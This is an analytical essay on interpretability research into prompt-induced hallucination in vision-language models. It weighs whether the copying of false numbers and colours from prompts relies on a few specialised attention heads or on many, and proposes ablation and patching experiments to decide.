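In a specialised circuit, a few heads produce most of a behaviour and do little else, while in a distributed circuit, many heads each contribute a modest share. The best number of heads to remove may indicate which type a model uses. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* reports that Qwen2-VL's results peaked with three heads removed, while the other two models gained with up to ten removed. It infers that Qwen2-VL relies on a few highly specialised heads and that the behaviour is distributed more widely in the others.

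The inference is reasonable. If three heads do nearly all the copying in Qwen2-VL, removing them should bring nearly all the benefit. Removing a fourth and fifth should add nothing, and the flip rate did stay at 67 per cent. Removing more could only cause harm, because the remaining heads would mostly do other work. If ten or more heads share the copying, each removal should correct a few more answers, as happened in the other two models.

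The single-head flip rates point the same way. The top three heads account for 63 per cent of the sum of the ten published rates in Qwen2-VL, compared with 44 per cent in each of the other models. Ten equal heads would give 30 per cent. The effective number of heads uses all ten rates:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i F(h_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i F(h_i)^2}.$$

It equals 10 when all the rates are the same and approaches 1 when one head dominates. It is 5.9 for Qwen2-VL, 8.7 for LLaVA-OneVision and 8.9 for Janus-Pro. Both measures can be calculated from the study's published rates, though they don't appear in the study itself.

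This support is weaker than it looks because it covers only ten of the 784 heads. If 50 more heads in Qwen2-VL each corrected 3 per cent of the hallucinations, the top three would hold 29 per cent of the total instead of 63, and the mechanism would look distributed. This remains possible because the study doesn't report the rates below rank ten.

Removing three heads also works about equally well in all three models, correcting 65 to 72 per cent of the hallucinations. If a circuit counts as concentrated when three heads account for about two thirds of the behaviour, all three models have one. Qwen2-VL differs from the other two mainly after the fifth head is removed.

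### What an early peak can mean

A correct answer requires two things: the model must stop copying the false number, and it must still be able to give the true one. Let $C(m)$ be the share of samples in which removing $m$ heads stops the copying, and $D(m)$ the share of those in which the removal also prevents a correct answer. The flip rate is then

$$F(m) = C(m)\,\bigl[1 - D(m)\bigr].$$

The best size depends on both terms, so a peak at three heads can have more than one cause. In an invented example, ten heads share the copying equally, and removing any one of them independently stops it in a random 30 per cent of samples. Removing three stops it in 66 per cent of samples, and removing all ten stops it in 97 per cent. Suppose the fourth head to be removed is also needed for writing a sensible answer, and removing it ruins 95 per cent of the outputs. The flip rate then peaks at 66 per cent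 with three heads removed and is only 5 per cent with ten removed. The sweep looks like evidence for three specialised heads, even though all ten share the copying equally.

| | The next heads are harmless to remove | One of the next heads is indispensable |
|---|---|---|
| **A few heads do the copying** | Quick rise, then a level stretch | Quick rise, then an early fall |
| **Many heads do the copying** | Steady rise | Rise cut short by an early fall |

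The level flip rate between three and five heads is therefore better evidence for a concentrated mechanism in Qwen2-VL than the peak. If the indispensable head in the invented example were moved to sixth place, the flip rate would climb to 83 per cent at five heads, but Qwen2-VL's rate didn't climb. This evidence isn't conclusive, because LLaVA-OneVision's rate was also nearly level between three and five heads before it rose again.

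Removing ten heads instead of three gains 11 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 13 for Janus-Pro. These gains are too large to be chance with samples of a few hundred, so some of the heads ranked fourth to tenth must contribute to copying in these models. Ten heads are still only about 1 per cent of the total, so "distributed" here means spread over a group that is slightly larger but still small.

A specialised circuit should also contribute little to other tasks, and the evidence for this is weaker for Qwen2-VL than for the other two models. Removing only three of its heads lowered its score on the copying test, which suggests that those heads also handle legitimate copying.

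### Two models with the same language model

Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision both build on Qwen2-7B, so a head label such as L0H3 refers to the same original weights in both. Their top-ten lists share five heads: L0H3, L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The two models share four heads in the first layer, which supplies five of Qwen2-VL's ten heads and seven of LLaVA-OneVision's. Part of this overlap could arise because both lists favour that layer, but choosing five and seven of its 28 heads at random would give only 1.25 shared heads on average, and four or more in less than 1 per cent of cases. The overlap is good evidence for the waterlily study's conclusion that prompt-induced hallucination comes mainly from the language model and not from the vision components.

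Yang and colleagues found related evidence that the hallucination heads they identified are inherited from the language model. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its original language model, Vicuna-7B, the same text, with a placeholder for the image in Vicuna's input. The two models' attention patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.84 for the top hallucination head (1 means identical) and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head. In MiniGPT-4 and its language model, Llama-2-7B, the figures were 0.93 and 0.59. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.81 for hallucination-sensitive heads in LLaVA-7B and Vicuna-7B.

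Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning and tracked how attention changed over 5,000 steps. Attention changed noticeably more slowly in the top three hallucination heads than in the top three non-hallucination heads. These results cover only attention patterns, so they don't show how much the information passed on by the heads changed. They also come from other models and concern a different kind of hallucination.

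If Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision inherited the same copying route, it would be odd for that route to be specialised in one and distributed in the other. A simpler explanation is that the route is similar in both, and Qwen2-VL's ranking happens to put one or more indispensable heads just below the copying heads. Four of the five heads ranked sixth to tenth in Qwen2-VL are absent from LLaVA-OneVision's top ten.

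However, the two models' training diverged after Qwen2, with different images, encoders and instructions. That training could have given the same head a different function in each model, or moved much of the copying to other heads in only one of them. All five shared heads have a larger effect in LLaVA-OneVision, from 1.3 times as large for L0H3 to 3.6 times for L0H24. The comparison therefore casts doubt on the inference from group size but can't refute it.

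Flip rates can also exaggerate differences of this kind. Suppose that, in two models, removing head A lowers the margin between the false number and the true one by 1.5, and removing head B lowers it by 0.5. Margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both models, but they average 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. In the first model, removing A corrects 29 per cent of the hallucinations and removing B corrects 4.5 per cent, a ratio of more than six to one. In the second, the figures are 77 and 28 per cent, a ratio of less than three to one. The first model therefore looks much more specialised, even though removing each head changes the margin by the same amount in both models.

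Qwen2-VL repeated the prompted number in 56.5 per cent of answers and LLaVA-OneVision in 42.6 per cent, which is consistent with Qwen2-VL having larger margins. But Janus-Pro repeated it most often, at 64.1 per cent, and its flip rates are the least concentrated. Larger margins therefore can't account for all the differences between models, though Janus-Pro also has a different language model.

Because the labels match, a researcher could swap the two models' lists of heads. Removing Qwen2-VL's ten heads from LLaVA-OneVision would show whether the same combination also breaks generation there. Removing LLaVA-OneVision's ten from Qwen2-VL would be more informative. If Qwen2-VL still wrote properly and its flip rate rose well above 67 per cent, its copying would involve more than three heads, and the early peak would be due to the particular heads ranked next in its own list.

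### Entry points and later relays

Which layers contain the important heads affects how concentrated a mechanism appears. In all three models in the waterlily study, the top-ten heads come from early and middle layers, with a cluster at the start. Three of Janus-Pro's ten are in the first two layers. The researchers suggest that the prompt's number enters the computation there, before the model has combined much of the text with the image.

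Other studies find the relevant heads in later layers. Yang and colleagues identified hallucination heads in the middle and deeper layers, where most of the heads in Jiang and colleagues' study of false premises also lie. Kim and colleagues located the heads that carry image information to the text in the middle to late layers.

These findings can both be true. One early head might mark "four" as the number of flowers, and twenty later heads might each carry a little of that information to the answer. Removing the early head would stop most of the copying, while removing any one of the twenty would have little effect. Ranking heads by total effect would reveal a specialised circuit, while studying the later layers would reveal a distributed one. A claim about how concentrated a mechanism is should specify which stage it refers to.

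### Experiments that separate the explanations

The two explanations of Qwen2-VL's early peak predict different results in several experiments. In the table, "few heads" means that the top three heads do nearly all the copying. "Many heads" means that ten or more share the copying and that at least one of those ranked sixth to tenth is necessary for a correct answer.

| Experiment | Few heads | Many heads |
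|---|---|---|
| Add up the effects of all 784 heads | The top three hold most of the total | Small effects further down hold most of it |
| Remove all ten, then restore one at a time | The best group of nine corrects about 67% | The best group of nine corrects clearly more |
| Remove ranks 4 to 10 and keep 1 to 3, leaving out any indispensable head | Few corrections | Many corrections |
| Supply the false number through the top three alone | The model often writes "four" | The model seldom writes "four" |
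| Remove the false number from the other heads | The model still writes "four" | The model mostly stops writing "four" |
| Repeat the sweep with colours | Three heads again give most of the benefit | Further heads again add to it |

Adding up the heads' effects requires a continuous score, such as the change in the margin, instead of the flip rate. Noise is a problem when summing over hundreds of heads. If 780 heads have no real effect, each still gets a small score by chance, and together these scores can exceed the effect of the important heads. One could use half of the samples to choose the top heads and the other half to measure their share, with signed scores so that the noise can cancel in the total.

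If a single head is responsible for the collapse, restoring it alone should rescue the answers, and restoring any of the other nine should not. If several heads can each do the same indispensable job, restoring any one of them should help. The size of the recovery can then be used to distinguish the two explanations of the copying. If the heads' effects are independent, removing nine would correct about 76 per cent of the hallucinations, compared with 67 per cent for removing the top three. A paired comparison on 350 samples would usually be enough to detect that difference. If no single restoration helps, the researcher can try restoring each of the 45 possible pairs.

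Removing any one of the seven heads ranked 4 to 10 corrects between 5 and 8 per cent of hallucinations in Qwen2-VL. Removing all seven together should correct about 8 per cent if each removal corrects the same easy samples, or about 39 per cent, as much as removing L0H3 alone, if each corrects an independent random share. Assuming independence, the figure is 66 per cent in Janus-Pro and 81 per cent in LLaVA-OneVision. If Qwen2-VL's answers become unusable even with the top three heads intact, the damage doesn't depend on removing those three, and the experiment needs repeating with the head whose removal causes the damage left in place.

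To test whether the top three heads are enough to produce the error, we can run the model on the true prompt, "Describe the 3 waterlilies", but replace those heads' outputs with the ones they produced for the false prompt, "Describe the 4 waterlilies". The prompts have the same length, so the positions line up, and all later parts of the model can respond normally. If the answer changes to "four", the three heads are enough. Removing the other 781 heads would not work as a test, because no model could write after that.

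The researcher can also run the false prompt and replace the outputs of the heads ranked, say, 4 to 50 with their outputs for the true prompt. This removes mainly the false number and keeps most of what those heads do. If the model still writes "four", the copying doesn't depend on them. If it no longer writes "four", the result is harder to interpret, because some of these heads may only relay what the top three supply.

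Keeping a group of heads and removing it can lead to opposite conclusions about the same mechanism. In the image-to-text study by Kim and colleagues, for example, preserving most of the answer took far fewer heads than destroying it. A mechanism with many backups can therefore look specialised when researchers measure how many heads are enough to produce the answer, but distributed when they measure how many must be removed to prevent it. The number that must be removed matters more for correcting hallucinations.

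Averages can also hide heads that specialise in particular samples. Kim and colleagues found that some heads mattered for nearly every photograph and others for only a few, and that photographs of similar objects relied on similar heads. If one head copied numbers into descriptions of flowers and another into descriptions of cats, each would have only a modest effect when averaged over all pictures. Recording which samples each removal corrects would reveal this division, and the ranking runs already produce that information.

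The collapse may depend on the replacement value. Jiang and colleagues used zero ablation because replacing activations with their mean made the generated text unstable, but the waterlily study uses a mean throughout. Repeating the ten-head ablation in Qwen2-VL with zeros, or with outputs from the true prompt, would show whether the peak at three heads comes from the model or the ablation method.

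### What the colour task adds

The waterlily study has already tested transfer at the chosen group sizes. It gives the share of colour answers that repeated the false colour before and after ablation.

| Model and heads removed | Before | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 10 | 99.0% | 4.8% | 94.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 | 79.7% | 20.3% | 59.5 |
| Janus-Pro, 10 | 85.2% | 44.6% | 40.6 |

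The study's 94 per cent figure for LLaVA-OneVision is therefore a fall in percentage points, so false colours were very common before the ablation. Some of the improvement comes from answers that no longer mention a colour. These made up 16 per cent of LLaVA-OneVision's answers after the ablation and about 10 per cent in each of the other models.

Qwen2-VL's three heads do more than copy numbers. If they are specialised, it is for something like following the prompt's description of an object. Removing Janus-Pro's ten heads corrected 78 per cent of the counting errors, but the effect transferred less well. Some of these heads may deal mainly with numbers, or Janus-Pro may copy colours partly through other heads. By this measure, Janus-Pro's heads are the more task-specific, although its mechanism is supposedly distributed.

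Testing the colour task at every group size would provide the missing comparison. If the benefit in Qwen2-VL again levelled off at three heads, the case for a small copying circuit would be much stronger. If performance collapsed at the same group size as in the counting task, that would suggest the extra heads do something both tasks need.

### How the cut-off determines the number of heads

Some studies measure concentration by counting heads above a cut-off. Yang and colleagues did this for three LLaVA models, calling a hallucination head salient if its contrastive score was more than 25 per cent of the highest score in the same model.

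| Model | Salient heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 42 | 4.1% |
| LLaVA-13B | 37 | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-34B | 10 | 0.3% |

They conclude that hallucination heads become rarer as models grow and receive enough further training, but acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of the language model, training data and image processing. The 34B model belongs to a later LLaVA version than the other two, so the largest drop coincides with several of these changes.

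The cut-off is also a problem because it is proportional to the highest head score. If that score doubled and every other score stayed the same, the cut-off would double too, and the number of salient heads could fall sharply even though the other heads were behaving exactly as before.

Applying different cut-offs to the ten published flip rates in the waterlily study shows how much the choice matters.

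| Cut-off | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% of the top head's rate | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| More than 25% of the top head's rate | 3 | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| More than 15% of the top head's rate | 9 | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| Corrects more than 15% of hallucinations | 3 | 5 | at least 10 |

Under Yang and colleagues' rule, Qwen2-VL has three salient heads, the same as its best group size. Lowering the cut-off from 25 to 15 per cent triples the count. Qwen2-VL has the fewest salient heads in every row, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than any single count.

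Finding only a few salient heads also doesn't show that they account for most of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues applied their adaptive intervention to all three LLaVA models, apparently to 20 heads in each. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.8 to 29.6 per cent in the 7B model, from 48.6 to 38.8 in the 13B model, and from 23.2 to 20.4 in the 34B model. These are relative reductions of 43, 20 and 12 per cent.

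If ten heads caused most of the hallucinations in the 34B model, intervening on 20 should have reduced them much more than it did. The remaining hallucinations may come from many weak heads below the cut-off, from MLPs, or from errors in the image encoder. The intervention may also suit the 7B model best, because Yang and colleagues developed it on that model. In any case, the fall from 42 salient heads to 10 is poor evidence that larger models have more specialised hallucination circuits.

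*Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5-7B as using visual information mainly in a specialised subset of heads. It sorts heads by how much attention they give the image, with a threshold based on the distribution of those weights. Such a threshold nearly always picks out a subset, however the work is divided. Kim and colleagues concluded that many heads in the same model help transfer image information, and they found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. The two studies probably disagree because one measures attention to the image and the other measures contribution.

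### Many driving heads and a few strong resisting heads

Jiang and colleagues compared how concentrated the driving and resisting heads are within the same models. For each question $x$ with a false premise, let

$$L(x) = \log p(\text{false answer} \mid x) - \log p(\text{true answer} \mid x),$$

which is positive when the model favours the false premise. They ran each question in its false version and in a neutral version about the same image. Next they inserted one head's output from the neutral run into the false run and recorded how far $L$ fell. A head's importance is the average fall over 256 questions. A positive value means that the head drives the hallucination, and a negative value means that it resists it.

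Across five models, the driving heads had on average 1.51 times the total importance of the resisting heads, but their importance was less concentrated. The top five driving heads held 14.0 per cent of their group's total, while the top five resisting heads held 27.2 per cent of theirs. The top five resisting heads therefore had more combined importance than the top five driving heads, at about 27 units against 21 if the resisting total is set to 100 and the driving total to 151.

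The resisting importance is only relatively concentrated, since almost three quarters of it lies outside the top five heads. Sampling noise probably lowers both top-five percentages, because it gives hundreds of unimportant heads small scores that inflate the totals. The lists of heads were fairly stable, with two halves of the data agreeing on 79.6 per cent of the top 30 driving heads and 64.7 per cent of the top 30 resisting heads. The lower agreement would be expected if only a few resisting heads matter and the order of the rest is mostly chance.

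This pattern would make an early peak likely even where copying is distributed. Removing driving heads brings gradual gains, but also removing one strong resisting head can undo much of the benefit at once. This possibility is worth testing directly because one of the five models was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to Qwen2-VL. The evidence is indirect because Jiang and colleagues studied missing objects, and the heads they found are mostly deeper in the network than those from the counting task.

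They also chose the number of driving heads to remove by testing groups of 0.5 to 15 per cent of all heads on validation data. Small groups reduced hallucination too little, and large ones reduced accuracy on ordinary questions too much. They settled on 30 heads in both Qwen models, 47 in InternVL3-8B, 50 in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 64 in LLaVA-7B. These numbers depend on how much damage further removals do as well as on how widely the driving effect is spread, so it is hard to infer a mechanism from group size.

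### One gating head in InternVL3

At the other extreme, a single head may control whether information reaches the answer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, looked for such a head using questions about which quarter of a picture contains an object. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each quarter and used the differences to push the representation of the object's name towards another quarter:

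$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(C_{\text{target}} - C_{\text{source}}),$$

where $C$ is the average for a quarter and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then measured how often the model's preferred answer changed to the target, minus the same rate for a random push of equal size.

In InternVL3-8B, the push changed the answer when the prompt asked for a letter alone (a score of 0.236), but the score was zero when the prompt said "Let's think step by step". Something seemed to stop the position from affecting the immediate answer, so Wang and Xu zeroed heads one at a time in four later layers to see whether the effect returned. Removing head 21 in layer 27 raised the score by 0.062 with 50 pictures per quarter and by 0.063 with 100. Removing it had almost no effect with the letter-only prompt (0.007), which suggests that the head's role is specific to step-by-step prompts.

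The same search in nine layers of LLaVA-OneVision found no comparable head. Wang and Xu conclude that the gate is concentrated in InternVL3-8B and distributed in LLaVA-OneVision. They write that no LLaVA head passed their cut-off of 0.03 for a notable effect, but the best one scored 0.040 with 50 pictures per quarter and dropped to 0.013 only when they used 100. In InternVL3-8B, a head in layer 17 also passed narrowly, at 0.032, but they don't report testing it on a larger sample. With small samples and more than a hundred heads per search, a few scores near the cut-off are likely to be chance. The head in layer 27 is more convincing because its effect held up in the larger test.

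Even so, it is unclear what that head does. Before any head was removed, the step-by-step score in the search was between 0.072 and 0.095, so the gate was already partly open, although the main experiment reports a score of zero for the same model and type of prompt. Removing the head raised the score to about 0.158, well below the 0.236 for the letter-only prompt, so other parts of the model must account for the rest of the difference.

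Another reason for doubt is that Wang and Xu describe testing 32 heads per layer, but InternVL3-8B's language model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28. If their code cut each layer's 3,584 numbers into 32 equal slices, "head 21" would combine parts of the real heads 18 and 19. Checking the slice width in the code would show whether this happened.

The negative result in LLaVA-OneVision is also weak evidence for a distributed gate. Removing heads one at a time would miss two heads that can each close the gate alone, a head in one of the unsearched layers, or a gate in the MLPs. To show that the gate is distributed across many heads, Wang and Xu would need to find a group of heads whose joint removal reopens the route and compare the effect with that of removing layer-matched random groups.
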